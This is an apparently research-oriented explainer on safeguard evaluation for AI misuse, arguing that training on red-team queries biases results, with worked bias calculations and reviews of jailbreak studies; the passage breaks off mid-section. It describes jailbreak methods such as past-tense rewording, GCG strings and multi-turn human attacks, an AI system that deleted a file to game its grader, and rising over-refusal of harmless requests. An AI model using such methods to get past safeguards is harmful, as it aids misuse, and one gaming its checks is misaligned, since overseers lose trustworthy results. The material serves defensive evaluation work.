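# Keeping Red-Team Queries out of Safeguard Training: Overfitting and the Validity of Safeguard Evaluations

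## What does a safeguard evaluation measure, and what does the rule say?

A misuse safeguard is a technical measure that stops users from getting harmful help from an AI system, such as help with a cyberattack or with making a pathogen. Developers test their safeguards by red teaming, which means having people or programs try to get past them and measuring how hard this is. The result helps developers judge whether a model is fit for release. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to its own high-risk threshold, and Anthropic introduced a stricter tier of protections, called ASL-3, for a new model. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) cite both announcements in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* and expect that safe deployment may soon depend on safeguards.

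A paper by researchers from Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute, MATS and MIT describes how a hypothetical developer could test its safeguards and use the results to argue that the remaining risk is low. In this example, the developer may not train the safeguards on the red team's queries, except through the routine patching that also runs once the model is public. Otherwise, the safeguards could become good at stopping that red team in particular, and the test would overstate the protection against everyone else.

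### The safeguards

Clymer and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that runs on the developer's own servers, so every request and reply passes through systems the developer controls. In refusal training, the developer trains the assistant itself to follow a written set of principles (a "constitution") that prohibits answers likely to help someone cause large-scale harm.

Classifiers are models separate from the assistant. An input classifier checks each request and rejects harmful ones before they reach the assistant. An output classifier then checks the request and reply together and blocks harmful replies. Both log what they block. A user who keeps making suspicious requests faces a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban, and in egregious cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name.

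The remaining safeguards deal with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to fulfil a request its safeguards should block. The developer pays a bounty to people who report jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets once the price falls to a level a novice attacker might pay. Every 24 hours, in a process called vulnerability patching, it adds newly found jailbreaks to the training data of the assistant and the classifiers and updates both.

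Refusal training and classifiers both rely on the kind of examples a red team produces, so a developer with a collection of successful attacks has an obvious reason to train on them. This creates a difficulty because the attacks are also the record of a test.

### Measuring effort

A developer would learn little from testing only whether anyone can break the safeguards, because the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks (single techniques that work across a range of harmful requests) in every system it examined. The effort required varies much more. Between two models released six months apart, the time the institute's experts needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

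An evaluation can also measure how much money it takes to break a safeguard. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, assembled more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the report puts the cost for those models above $14,200. That figure is the cost of one unsuccessful search using known techniques, and an attacker with a new idea might pay less.

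Any such number describes how a particular defence performed against particular attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists factors that can significantly change the outcome of red teaming, including who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds of attack they get. It also warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate depends on the method of attack and the scoring rule as well as the model.

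### One evaluation, from the request list to the cost curve

In the evaluation that Clymer and colleagues describe, specialists in the relevant threat first write a fixed list of harmful requests that the red team must get the assistant to fulfil. The list should cover each stage of a route to harm, roughly in proportion to the help a real attacker would need at that stage. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to a red team, the developer may substitute safer ones but has to justify the substitution.

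The red team stands in for a "novice actor", someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer hires contractors for their record of evading safeguards, pays them a flat wage plus a bonus for the risk they demonstrate, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. Members of the public can also take part through a bounty programme, which pays them only for requests they fulfil. Nobody on the team should hold equity in the developer, since a shareholder might prefer to see the model pass.

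Each red teamer then works through the list in any order. For each harmful request, they may type whatever they like, so they can reword the request, split it up, or spread the work over many conversations. Each message they type is a red-team query, and one harmful request may take hundreds of them. When a red teamer believes they have the information, they submit the relevant parts of the assistant's replies for grading. A grade of 0 means the material is no help, and a grade of 1 means it is as helpful as the answer from the pre-mitigation assistant, a version of the model that the developer has trained to answer everything. The red teamer sees the grade and can try again, subject to a limit on how often (Clymer and colleagues suggest once every five minutes), and moves on when the grade is high enough.

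These arrangements mostly make the red team's job easier than a real attacker's. A red teamer who submits a wrong answer can submit another, without losing the time a novice would lose by acting on wrong information. Red teamers can also start with whatever looks easiest, while a novice needs help with particular steps in a particular order. The developer makes the task easier deliberately because, if the evaluation has to err, it should make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

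The main evaluation does not ban red teamers' accounts, because repeated bans would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results noisier. Instead, the developer tells a red teamer when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second red team, which tries to get around the identity checks, estimates how large the penalty should be.

The evaluation produces one safeguard evasion cost curve per red teamer, which relates the time spent evading safeguards to the number of harmful requests fulfilled. Suppose the list has 20 harmful requests (the numbers here are invented, and the example ignores patching). One red teamer fulfils no requests for 30 hours, then finds a method that works on many of them and fulfils twelve in the next five hours. Her curve is flat and then climbs steeply. A colleague finds only narrow tricks and fulfils about one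 request every three hours, so his curve rises steadily and also reaches about twelve after 35 hours. Their totals are about the same, but the curves show that an attacker who gives up after 20 hours would fulfil no requests using her approach and six using his.

The developer combines the curves and extrapolates them into a general relation between effort and requests fulfilled. An "uplift model" then converts this relation into an estimate of the expected harm from deployment. If the curves overstate the time real attackers would need, the estimate will be too low.

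### The safety case

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Some safety cases for AI rest on inability, meaning that the model is not capable enough to help with the harm. Clymer and colleagues assume that their assistant could give meaningful help if nothing stopped it, so the developer has to argue from its safeguards instead. Their work builds on the five-step process in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, and the institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents their work as one pathway, not the only one.

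The argument is a tree of numbered claims. At the top is C0: the assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a set threshold. Below it, C1 narrows the danger to a single route to harm, C2 concerns the safeguards along that route, and C3 is a claim that the safeguards will stay in place. The branch that matters here runs down from C2:

- C2.2: safeguard evaluations give a cautious upper bound on the risk one month ahead.
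  - C2.2.1: the main evaluation is conservative, meaning that it does not overrate the safeguards.
    - C2.2.1.2: the harmful requests are typical of what attackers would ask for.
    - C2.2.1.3: the safeguards in the test are no stronger than the ones in deployment.
    - C2.2.1.4: red teamers are on average more competent than novice attackers, with competitive resources and good incentives.
    - C2.2.1.5: the model behaves in the test as it would in deployment.

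The one-month period in C2.2 comes from C2.1, where the developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if evaluations show that risk is on course to exceed the threshold. The red team therefore keeps working after release, and the quality of its evidence matters for as long as the model is available.

### Training sets, test sets and overfitting

The reason for the rule comes from ordinary machine learning. Developers divide their examples into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which they use to check the model on examples it has not seen. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, part of the manual for a widely used software library, explains why the two must be separate. A model that merely repeated the labels of the examples it had seen would score perfectly on those examples but fail on new ones, a problem called overfitting.

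Google's *Datasets*, a unit of the company's machine-learning course, illustrates the danger with a spam filter. A team splits its emails 80–20 into a training set and a test set, trains the filter, and finds 99% precision on both, meaning that 99% of the emails marked as spam really are spam. The team expected somewhat lower precision on the test set, so it rechecks the data and finds that many test emails are copies of training emails, because nobody removed duplicates before the split. The test result therefore partly reflects the filter's performance on emails it was trained on, and the team still doesn't know how well the filter would do on new spam.

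Deleting exact copies would fix that fault, but it would do less if most of the emails came from one spammer who rewrote the same message a thousand times. No two emails would match word for word, yet a filter that had learned this spammer's habits would do well on the test and might do badly on the next spammer. A red team is similar, because a limited number of people with favourite methods produce many differently worded queries from far fewer attack strategies. Kaur sets a related requirement for any safety evaluation, that robustness must extend beyond the specific test items, because otherwise a pass may show only that the system has "learned to pass".

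### The rule and its place in the argument

Clymer and colleagues state the rule: "The developer does not train against red team queries except via vulnerability patching." Their reason is that this keeps safeguards from overfitting to the red team's strategies. Patching is allowed because real attackers will face patching too.

The rule is the first of five pieces of evidence under C2.2.1.4, the claim about the red team's competence. It restricts training data, while the other four concern the people on the red team: their hiring (contractors need technical credentials), pay (large sums for success), conflicts of interest (no equity or similar stake) and resources (at least what a novice would have, including information about the safeguards).

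But skill at evading safeguards is always skill against particular safeguards. Because the developer hires and pays its red teamers, it has reason to think they start out ahead of the novices they represent. If it then trains its classifiers on everything they have typed, their best methods stop working, while an outsider who uses different methods loses little or nothing. The red teamers' lead over that outsider shrinks and may disappear, even though their credentials haven't changed. The developer can then no longer safely assume that its red teamers are the more dangerous attackers, so it can't infer that if they need 30 hours, a novice will need at least as long.

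The rule belongs under C2.2.1.4 rather than C2.2.1.3, which is about the safeguards themselves. If the developer trains on the red team's queries and then releases exactly the safeguards that result, the tested and deployed safeguards are identical, so C2.2.1.3 still holds. But the red team now represents everybody else less well, so C2.2.1.4 fails.

### What counts as a query?

The rule's wording is ambiguous because Clymer and colleagues use "query" in two senses. Often it means the assigned task. In their appendix on the red team, members may submit any input "when attempting to fulfill a query", and may paraphrase the query or break it up. But in the appendix on the list of harmful requests, the red team may submit any query to fulfil a harmful request, so "query" means the input. When discussing grading, they use both senses in one sentence: the red teamer can use whatever queries they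 want to extract the information that answers the query.

The rule could therefore forbid training on the harmful requests, on the inputs that red teamers type, or on both. If a developer trained its assistant to refuse the listed requests in their plain form, it would expose the list but not the red team's methods. Training on the inputs would expose the methods and probably much of the list, since most inputs contain some version of a request.

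The stated reason for the rule favours reading it as covering the inputs that red teamers type. The reason is to avoid overfitting to the red team's strategies, which appear in those inputs. The requests come from the threat specialists and contain no strategy for evading safeguards. The exception for patching also supports this reading. Patching adds jailbreaks, which are inputs, to the training data, so the exception makes most sense if the rule covers inputs.

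The harmful requests are still protected under this reading, because elsewhere in the paper Clymer and colleagues recommend keeping the requests, and the process that generated them, from the team that develops the safeguards, so that the safeguards do not overfit to them. A developer who followed the whole paper would therefore withhold both, under two separate provisions. It could still train its safeguards on the general subject. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer who tests on a safer substitute topic show that it trained refusals on that topic as thoroughly as on the dangerous one.

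Even on the better reading, the rule as written covers less than its purpose requires. A developer could read the red team's transcripts, work out the general method behind the successful attacks, and have its staff write a thousand new examples of that method for training. No red-team query would enter the training data, but the safeguards would still learn the red team's strategy, and the red team would lose its advantage over other attackers. If the purpose is to keep the red team representative, the restriction has to cover this practice too, which Clymer and colleagues do not discuss.

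The paper also offers no empirical support for the rule. The rule is one line in a list of evidence, with a sentence of explanation and no citation. The paper reports no experiment comparing how safeguards trained with and without a red team's queries perform against new attackers. This omission is understandable in a template for a hypothetical developer, where many of the other evidence lines just read "Expert assessment". A real developer would have to show that safeguards overfit to a red team in this way, and by enough to matter.

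## Why does training on the red team's queries make the result look too good?

If a developer trains on the red team's queries, the red team's results can become too optimistic a forecast of how well the safeguards will hold after release. The size of the error, or bias, is a difference between two attack success rates, where an attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get past the safeguards:

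bias = success rate of deployment attackers − success rate measured on the red team

Both rates describe the safeguards after training. If deployment attackers succeed in 20% of their attempts and the red team in 5% (invented numbers), the bias is 15 percentage points, and the test makes the safeguards look stronger than they are.

Part of this difference may have existed before the training. Write D0 and R0 for the success rates of deployment attackers and the red team before training, and D1 and R1 for the rates after it. Then

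D1 − R1 = (D0 − R0) + [(R0 − R1) − (D0 − D1)]

Here D0 − R0 is the starting gap between the two groups. The part in square brackets is overfitting to the red team, meaning how much more the training helped against the red team than against deployment attackers. If there is no starting gap, the bias is zero when the training helps equally against both groups, however much it helps.

A developer who hires experts hopes that the starting gap is negative. Suppose the red team begins with a success rate of 70% and deployment attackers with 50%. The test then overstates the attackers' success rate by 20 points, and training could lower the red team's rate by up to 20 points more than it lowers the attackers' rate without making the result too optimistic. The safety case's claim that red teamers are more competent than novices relies on this margin. But there are no deployment attackers to measure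 before release, so the developer doesn't know how large the margin was or how much of it training has removed.

### Five things a safeguard can fit

In the narrowest form of overfitting, a safeguard learns the exact wording of its training queries. A classifier trained on a query will probably block that query and near copies of it, but may let a paraphrase through. The duplicate emails in Google's spam-filter example hid a weakness of this kind. To remedy this, the developer only has to test on newly written queries.

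A safeguard can also overfit to an attack strategy. If the red team mostly wrapped its requests in fiction, a classifier trained on those queries may learn to flag fiction. It will then block new fictional requests but still miss other kinds of attack. Testing it on newly written queries would not reveal the problem if those queries all used fiction too. The developer has to sort the queries by strategy and keep all the queries for some strategies out of training. Sorting them takes judgement, because two people may group the same queries differently.

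The habits of individual red teamers can also shape the data. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers, about 50 of whom produced about 80% of the attacks. Some workers repeatedly filled in the same template because they earned more by finishing more tasks. A safeguard trained on such data could learn more about how those 50 people write than about attacks in general.

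Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) measured this effect outside security in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* They trained a language model on each of three datasets of questions and sentences that crowdworkers had written to test language understanding. On OpenBookQA, the model was up to 23 points less accurate on questions by writers absent from the training data than on a random sample of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for roughly half of the groups of new writers.

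Those writers might simply have set harder questions, so Geva and colleagues checked by moving between 10% and 30% of a prolific writer's examples into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's other examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points in two of the datasets, so the model had lacked training on the writer's habits. In the third dataset, which had 380 writers and about 400,000 examples, accuracy barely changed. Geva and colleagues recommend having different people write the test and the training data. That remedy also applies to red teams, although the numbers do not, because these writers weren't attacking anything.

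New red-teamers working from the same list of harmful requests will not expose the overfitting if the safeguard has overfitted to that list. An assistant might learn to decline the 20 requests on the list, however a user phrases them, and still answer another request when the answer would help an attacker just as much. To detect this, the developer needs a second list that the threat specialists write and the safeguard team never sees.

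It is hard to say how different the new requests must be. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) discuss the same question for tests of dangerous capabilities. They suggest that a new test item is different enough if connecting it to the old one is harder than solving it outright, but concede that this is difficult to establish in practice. A leaked item is more dangerous in a safeguard test than in a capability test, because it makes the system look safer than it is, whereas in a capability test it makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

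A safeguard can also fit the grader. Suppose the grading guide gives marks for five key facts, and the developer trains the assistant on graded transcripts. The assistant may learn to leave out those facts while still giving an attacker other useful help. Gekker and colleagues mention an AI system that had to produce output matching the contents of a file. It deleted the file, produced nothing, and got a nearly perfect score.

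Human graders have quirks too. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, three reviewers rated attacks that the attackers had already rated, and the four ratings often disagreed. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance, was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. A developer can check whether training has fitted a safeguard to its graders' quirks by having graders who played no part in the training regrade a sample of the test.

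A test containing only new strategies would be too hard if the aim is to estimate how well the safeguard will work in deployment, rather than in the worst case. Many real attackers will use the same strategies as the red team, because both groups can find them on the internet. The test should contain familiar and new strategies in about the proportions that real attackers will use, but the developer can only guess at those proportions before release.

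### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Before training, attacks succeed 80% of the time for both the red team and deployment attackers. The developer trains its safeguards on the red team's queries and then runs the same queries again, and 1% succeed.

New attackers arrive after release. In 60% of their attempts they use strategies that the red team also used, but in their own words, and 10% of these attempts succeed. In the other 40% they use strategies that were absent from the training data, and 80% of these succeed, as before. Their overall success rate is

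0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 80% = 6% + 32% = 38%

The bias is therefore 37 percentage points, most of it from the unseen strategies. If the developer had tested on new wording alone, it would have measured 10%, which is still 28 points too low.

In the evaluation that Clymer and colleagues describe, red teamers type new queries as they go, so the developer would not just be rerunning old ones. But the result can still be biased. Suppose the same people come back and use their familiar methods in 90% of attempts and unseen ones in 10%. They would succeed 17% of the time, which is closer to the true rate of 38% than 1% is, but still less than half of it.

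A safety case must convert these rates into amounts of time. Suppose each try takes half an hour and succeeds or fails independently of the others. An attacker whose tries succeed with probability p needs 1/p tries on average to succeed.

| Who attacks, and how | Attack success rate | Average time per fulfilled request |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reruns the old queries | 1% | 50 hours |
| Attackers put known strategies in new words | 10% | 5 hours |
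| The same red team returns with new queries | 17% | 2.9 hours |
| New attackers use known and unseen strategies | 38% | 1.3 hours |

The developer would overstate the time attackers need by a factor of 38. Because that time depends on 1/p, where p is the success rate, small errors matter most when the success rate is low. If the measured rate is 1% and the true rate is 2%, the bias is only one percentage point, but real attackers need half the estimated time.

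The figure of 1.3 hours assumes that each attacker switches at random between known and unseen strategies. If 60% of attackers used only known strategies and 40% used only unseen ones, the first group would need 5 hours per request and the second about 38 minutes, for an average of about 3.3 hours. Attackers who noticed which strategies worked would all need only about 38 minutes.

### From hours to risk

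The uplift model that Clymer and colleagues propose assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long a misuse attempt takes. The equation that brings in the safeguards is

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The symbols mean the following:

- r is the number of harmful requests the attacker has had fulfilled so far.
- Q is the number of requests the attacker gets through per day when the assistant has no safeguards, so r/Q is the number of days that r requests take.
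- E(r) is the total time the attacker spends evading safeguards to get r requests fulfilled. This is the quantity that the safeguard evaluation supplies.
- p_pre(t) is the probability that a misuse attempt succeeds after t days, if the attacker has the assistant without safeguards.
- p_post(t) is the same probability if the safeguards are in place.

On both sides of the equation, the attacker has the same r answers and so the same chance of success, but the attacker who faces safeguards gets those answers E(r) later. This assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order in both cases. E(r) is a random variable because some attackers are luckier than others, but its average is enough for an illustration.

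Suppose an attacker who works 8 hours a day needs 40 requests and gets through 2 a day without safeguards, so the work takes 20 days. At the measured 50 hours per request, evading the safeguards adds 2,000 hours, or 250 days. At the true 1.3 hours per request, it adds about 53 hours, or 6.6 days. The developer therefore estimates that the work takes 270 days with safeguards, when it really takes 26.6 days.

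On the measured figure, each request takes half a day of work and 6.25 days of evasion, so an attacker willing to spend 60 days gets about 9 requests fulfilled. That is as much progress as 4.4 days with an unprotected assistant. Clymer and colleagues assume that no novice succeeds in under two weeks, so the developer would put this attacker's chance of success at roughly zero. In reality, the attacker has all 40 answers before day 27 and makes as much progress in the 60 days as in about 45 days with an unprotected assistant.

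To get the total risk, the developer averages p_post over all attackers:

R = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of misuse attempts, D is the expected damage from a successful one, and f_T describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. Threat specialists estimate all three, but their estimates don't correct a mistake in E(r). The effect of that mistake depends on f_T. If two weeks means 14 days of work, an attacker in the example starts to have some chance of success after about 19 days, but after 189 days by the developer's figures. The developer would therefore count anyone who gives up between those two points as harmless. If nearly all attackers gave up within two weeks, the bias would make no difference to the estimated risk.

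Multiplying 50 hours by 40 requests also assumes that the attacker starts a new search for every request. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it, so E(r) stays at the length of the original search as r grows.

If every successful attack in the example were universal, even a 1% success rate would mean only 50 hours of evasion for all 40 requests, or 6.25 days instead of 250. That is slightly less than the 6.6 days new attackers need when they search separately for each request. A wrong assumption about whether each request needs a fresh search can therefore distort the estimate as badly as overfitting does. Real attacks usually fall between these two cases, because a method that works on one request will often work on some of the others, and the developer may patch it after a day. Developers therefore need the whole safeguard evasion cost curve, which can't be derived from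 a success rate per try.

Universal jailbreaks also make a gap in the red team's strategies more harmful, because attackers can copy a jailbreak from the internet instead of searching for their own. One outsider with a strategy unfamiliar to the red team can therefore reduce the effort for many others.

### Choosing between versions by their test scores

A developer can keep red-team queries out of training and still use the red team's results to improve its safeguards. It might train 20 versions of a classifier on other data, run the red team's attacks against each, and release the version that lets the fewest through. That version's score will be partly due to luck. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) calls this kind of error test set overfitting, to distinguish it from the ordinary gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on its test data.

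Suppose all 20 versions really let through 10% of attacks, and the developer tests each on its own random sample of 1,000 attacks. By chance alone, the best version will appear to let through about 8%, or about 5% if each sample has only 100 attacks. Testing all the versions on the same attacks would normally shrink this gap between the measured and true rates, since similar classifiers fail on many of the same inputs. Training on the test attacks could bring the measured rate close to zero.

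In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked for overfitting to the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used for almost ten years to compare classifiers. They built new test sets from the same sources by the same procedure, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

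The better, newer models tended to lose less accuracy on the new tests. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This suggests that years of choosing models by test score did not cause the fall. If they had, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had had the most time to adapt to the old test.

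Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. For ImageNet, they had asked at least ten crowdworkers whether each image showed the object in question. Average accuracy was 2 points above the original level on a test set of the images workers accepted most often, but 12 points below it on the set built to match the original. They could not rule out that reusing the old test had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

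*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. Kaggle divides each test set into a public and a private part, usually at random, which removes most of the uncertainty about whether one part is harder than the other. Contestants see their public score throughout the contest, but their private score only at the end. Every contest in the study had at least 1,000 entries, so contestants had many chances to tune to the public score. Even so, the two scores agreed closely, and among the best entries the apparent overfitting was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

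Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or non-random splits. In one contest on decoding brain activity, the test data came from seven people, and the organisers split it by person. A red team is more like that contest than a typical one, because a few people with different habits produce all the data.

Recht and colleagues offer two possible reasons why reuse did so little harm. Researchers may learn little from each test because they interact with it only in limited ways. The models they compare may also be similar, because researchers train them with similar methods on the same fixed training set. Mania, Miller and colleagues favour the second explanation in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019).

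Neither reason applies to a developer who trains on red-team queries. Each query in the training data gives the safeguard the full text of an attack and the right response to it, which is more information than a test score, a single number. The training set also grows with each round of red teaming. Recht and colleagues describe training on the test set as the extreme case of adapting to it, but their experiment did not test that case.

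Attackers, unlike photographs, also respond to a defence. In the worked example, attackers used known strategies in 60% of their attempts. If they notice that these strategies mostly fail and stop using them, their success rate rises from 38% to 80% without any change in the safeguards.

The image and Kaggle studies are good evidence that a developer can compare versions against the same attacks without much harm, as long as the attacks are numerous and varied. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes machine learning more reliable. But these results don't support training on the test attacks.

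### Is the improvement real?

Training a safeguard on the red team's queries does improve it, because those queries are real attacks. In the worked example, this training cut the success rate of deployment attackers from 80% to 38%. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) found a gain of this kind from training a filter on one example of each attack strategy plus machine-made imitations. Success rates fell more than 240-fold for the same strategies and more than 15-fold for unseen variants of them.

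But the old test can no longer show how large the gain is. In the worked example, the success rate of the old queries fell by 79 points, from 80% to 1%, while the success rate of deployment attackers fell by 42 points. To measure the real gain, the developer would need to test the safeguards before and after the change with people whose queries were kept out of training. If it tested only the new version, a high success rate could mean either that the safeguards were weak or that the red team was unusually good, much as the new ImageNet images turned out to be harder than the old ones.

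An inflated score does little damage when the goal is only to rank models. The image classifiers kept almost the same ranking on the new tests, so a researcher could have used the old scores to pick the best one. A safety case has to show that risk is below a stated threshold, so the scores themselves must be accurate.

Training on the red team's queries can also make the worse of two safeguard versions look better. Suppose a second version of the safeguards in the worked example was trained on a wide range of other attacks but none of the red team's queries. The red team's attacks succeed against it 15% of the time, and deployment attackers succeed 20% of the time. A developer who relied on the red team's old queries would release the version that scored 1%, and deployment attackers would get past it almost twice as often as they would the second version.

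## Does refusal training carry over to attacks it has not seen?

To find out whether safeguards overfit to the attacks in their training data, researchers have trained models to refuse harmful requests and then tested them on other kinds of attack. Most of these experiments use static attack sets, which are lists of attack prompts chosen before testing begins. These tests are lenient because nobody revises the attacks that fail.

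Unseen attacks may succeed more often than the attacks used in training only because they were stronger to begin with, so these experiments also need each attack's success rate against the undefended model. Some of the best-known studies don't include these figures.

### Harmful requests in the past tense

Developers can't list every way of phrasing a harmful request, so they rely on a model to generalize to new ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested this with a small change of grammar in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each of 100 harmful requests up to 20 times as a question about the past, and sent the results to eight models. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4 judged at least one of the replies harmful.

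The success rate against GPT-4o was 1% for direct requests and 88% for past-tense ones. Switching to the past tense raised the rate from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama 3 8B. Repeated attempts explain only part of the increase, since a single rewording worked on GPT-4o 57% of the time. The measured rate also depends on the judge, and with two other judges it was 65% and 73% for GPT-4o.

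Questions about the future worked less well, succeeding 61% of the time against GPT-4o but only 5% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that harmful requests in the training data may more often be about future or hypothetical events than past ones, or that models treat historical questions as less harmful.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested older attack strings on two OpenAI models. Other researchers had developed these strings against an open model called Vicuna using GCG, an automated method that searches for text to append to a harmful request. According to one judge, the strings worked 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% on the newer GPT-4o. According to the same judge, the past-tense attack worked 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% on GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that developers patch known attacks while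 their models remain vulnerable to new ones. Overfitting to known attacks would produce this pattern, but strings developed on Vicuna might also transfer poorly to GPT-4o for unrelated reasons.

Their fine-tuning experiment gives clearer evidence because they controlled the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal. They then tested the model on past-tense versions of the other 50 requests.

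| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense attack success rate | Refusals of harmless borderline requests |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The model had evidently learned more than the wording of its training examples, since the test requests were new to it. But GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded both the training and test requests, so the experiment didn't test rewordings from any other source. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the fine-tuned models only on present-tense and past-tense requests, so we can't tell whether learning to refuse past-tense questions also helped against future-tense ones or any other strategy.

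These results don't show how vulnerable current models are, because the newest models in the study, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, date from 2024. The attack succeeded 78% of the time against o1-preview and 84% against o1-mini, although many of the answers were less specific and so less useful to an attacker. Developers have known about the method for two years, and the fine-tuning experiment suggests that it is easy to block. In FAR.AI's search, combinations of published techniques still broke some leading models but failed against others.

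### A model trained against one attack

Adversarial training means attacking a model during its training and teaching it to resist the attacks. An early example is R2D2, a model from *HarmBench* (2024), a framework for comparing automated attacks and defences. R2D2 was trained to resist GCG, one of 18 attack methods that HarmBench lists from earlier work.

Training against GCG did not protect R2D2 from requests reworded in another tense. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's test, past-tense requests succeeded against it 98% of the time and future-tense requests 94%, the highest rate for each tense among the eight models.

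The adversarial training should not be blamed for all of this weakness. R2D2 was already worse at refusing direct requests, which succeeded 23% of the time, compared with at most 6% for the other seven models. The comparison also left out Zephyr, the model R2D2 was made from, and gave no figure for GCG itself, so it can't show how much more R2D2's training helped against GCG than against rewording.

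R2D2 is now mostly of historical interest. Researchers who tested defences in 2025 and 2026 typically trained them on broad mixtures of harmful prompts, which should leave them vulnerable to fewer attacks than training against one attack would.

### Human attackers and automated tests

A defence can also look stronger than it is because researchers tested it on too few kinds of attack, even if they never trained it on any of them. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) studied four defences that had done well against automated, single-message attacks. They instead hired experienced red teamers, who could hold a whole conversation with the model.

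Each defence protected a version of Llama 3 8B, and the red teamers attempted 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each red teamer had 30 minutes per request, and up to three could try the same request independently. Human reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the successes. Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks on the three open-source defences, and counted a request as fulfilled if any of them worked. The human success rate was still 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher. Against the fourth defence, a closed system called CYGNET, humans succeeded on 70.4% of requests, while its developers had reported 0% for every attack they tried.

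The two kinds of test also ranked CYGNET and an open defence called RR in opposite orders. CYGNET had done better against automated attacks, but the red teamers broke it more often. In the image-classifier studies, the old test sets had at least ranked the models correctly. Here, a developer who relied on the automated scores might have released the defence that was weaker against people. The comparison is rough, though, because CYGNET's automated scores came from its developers' own tests.

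Li and colleagues found a similar gap for unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. On 43 biology questions, red teamers with no technical background in biosecurity recovered the answer 25.6 percentage points more often than the six automated attacks combined.

Li and colleagues excluded defences trained against a particular attack, so these gaps don't measure overfitting to training attacks. The human red teamers could also see each reply and change their approach, so the results combine the effects of longer conversations, human skill and adaptation to the defence. Length probably mattered, because about 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one message. But Li and colleagues didn't test humans limited to one message, and they warn against treating their figures as a direct comparison of humans with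 machines.

People can still jailbreak newer models, but they have to work harder. Successful attacks in this study took 13 to 17 minutes on average, whereas the AI Security Institute's experts more recently needed several hours to find jailbreaks for biological misuse in one model. Li and colleagues have published 537 of their successful conversations, which are a poor test of any model trained on them.

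### Eight defences on familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing comparison with undefended models. The researchers applied eight defences to each of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The training data included 10,000 examples from WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. The familiar benchmark, WildGuardTest, belongs to the same collection, while the other eight benchmarks contain different kinds of attack. The paper describes these eight as sets of jailbreak samples, which suggests that the researchers fixed the prompts in advance.

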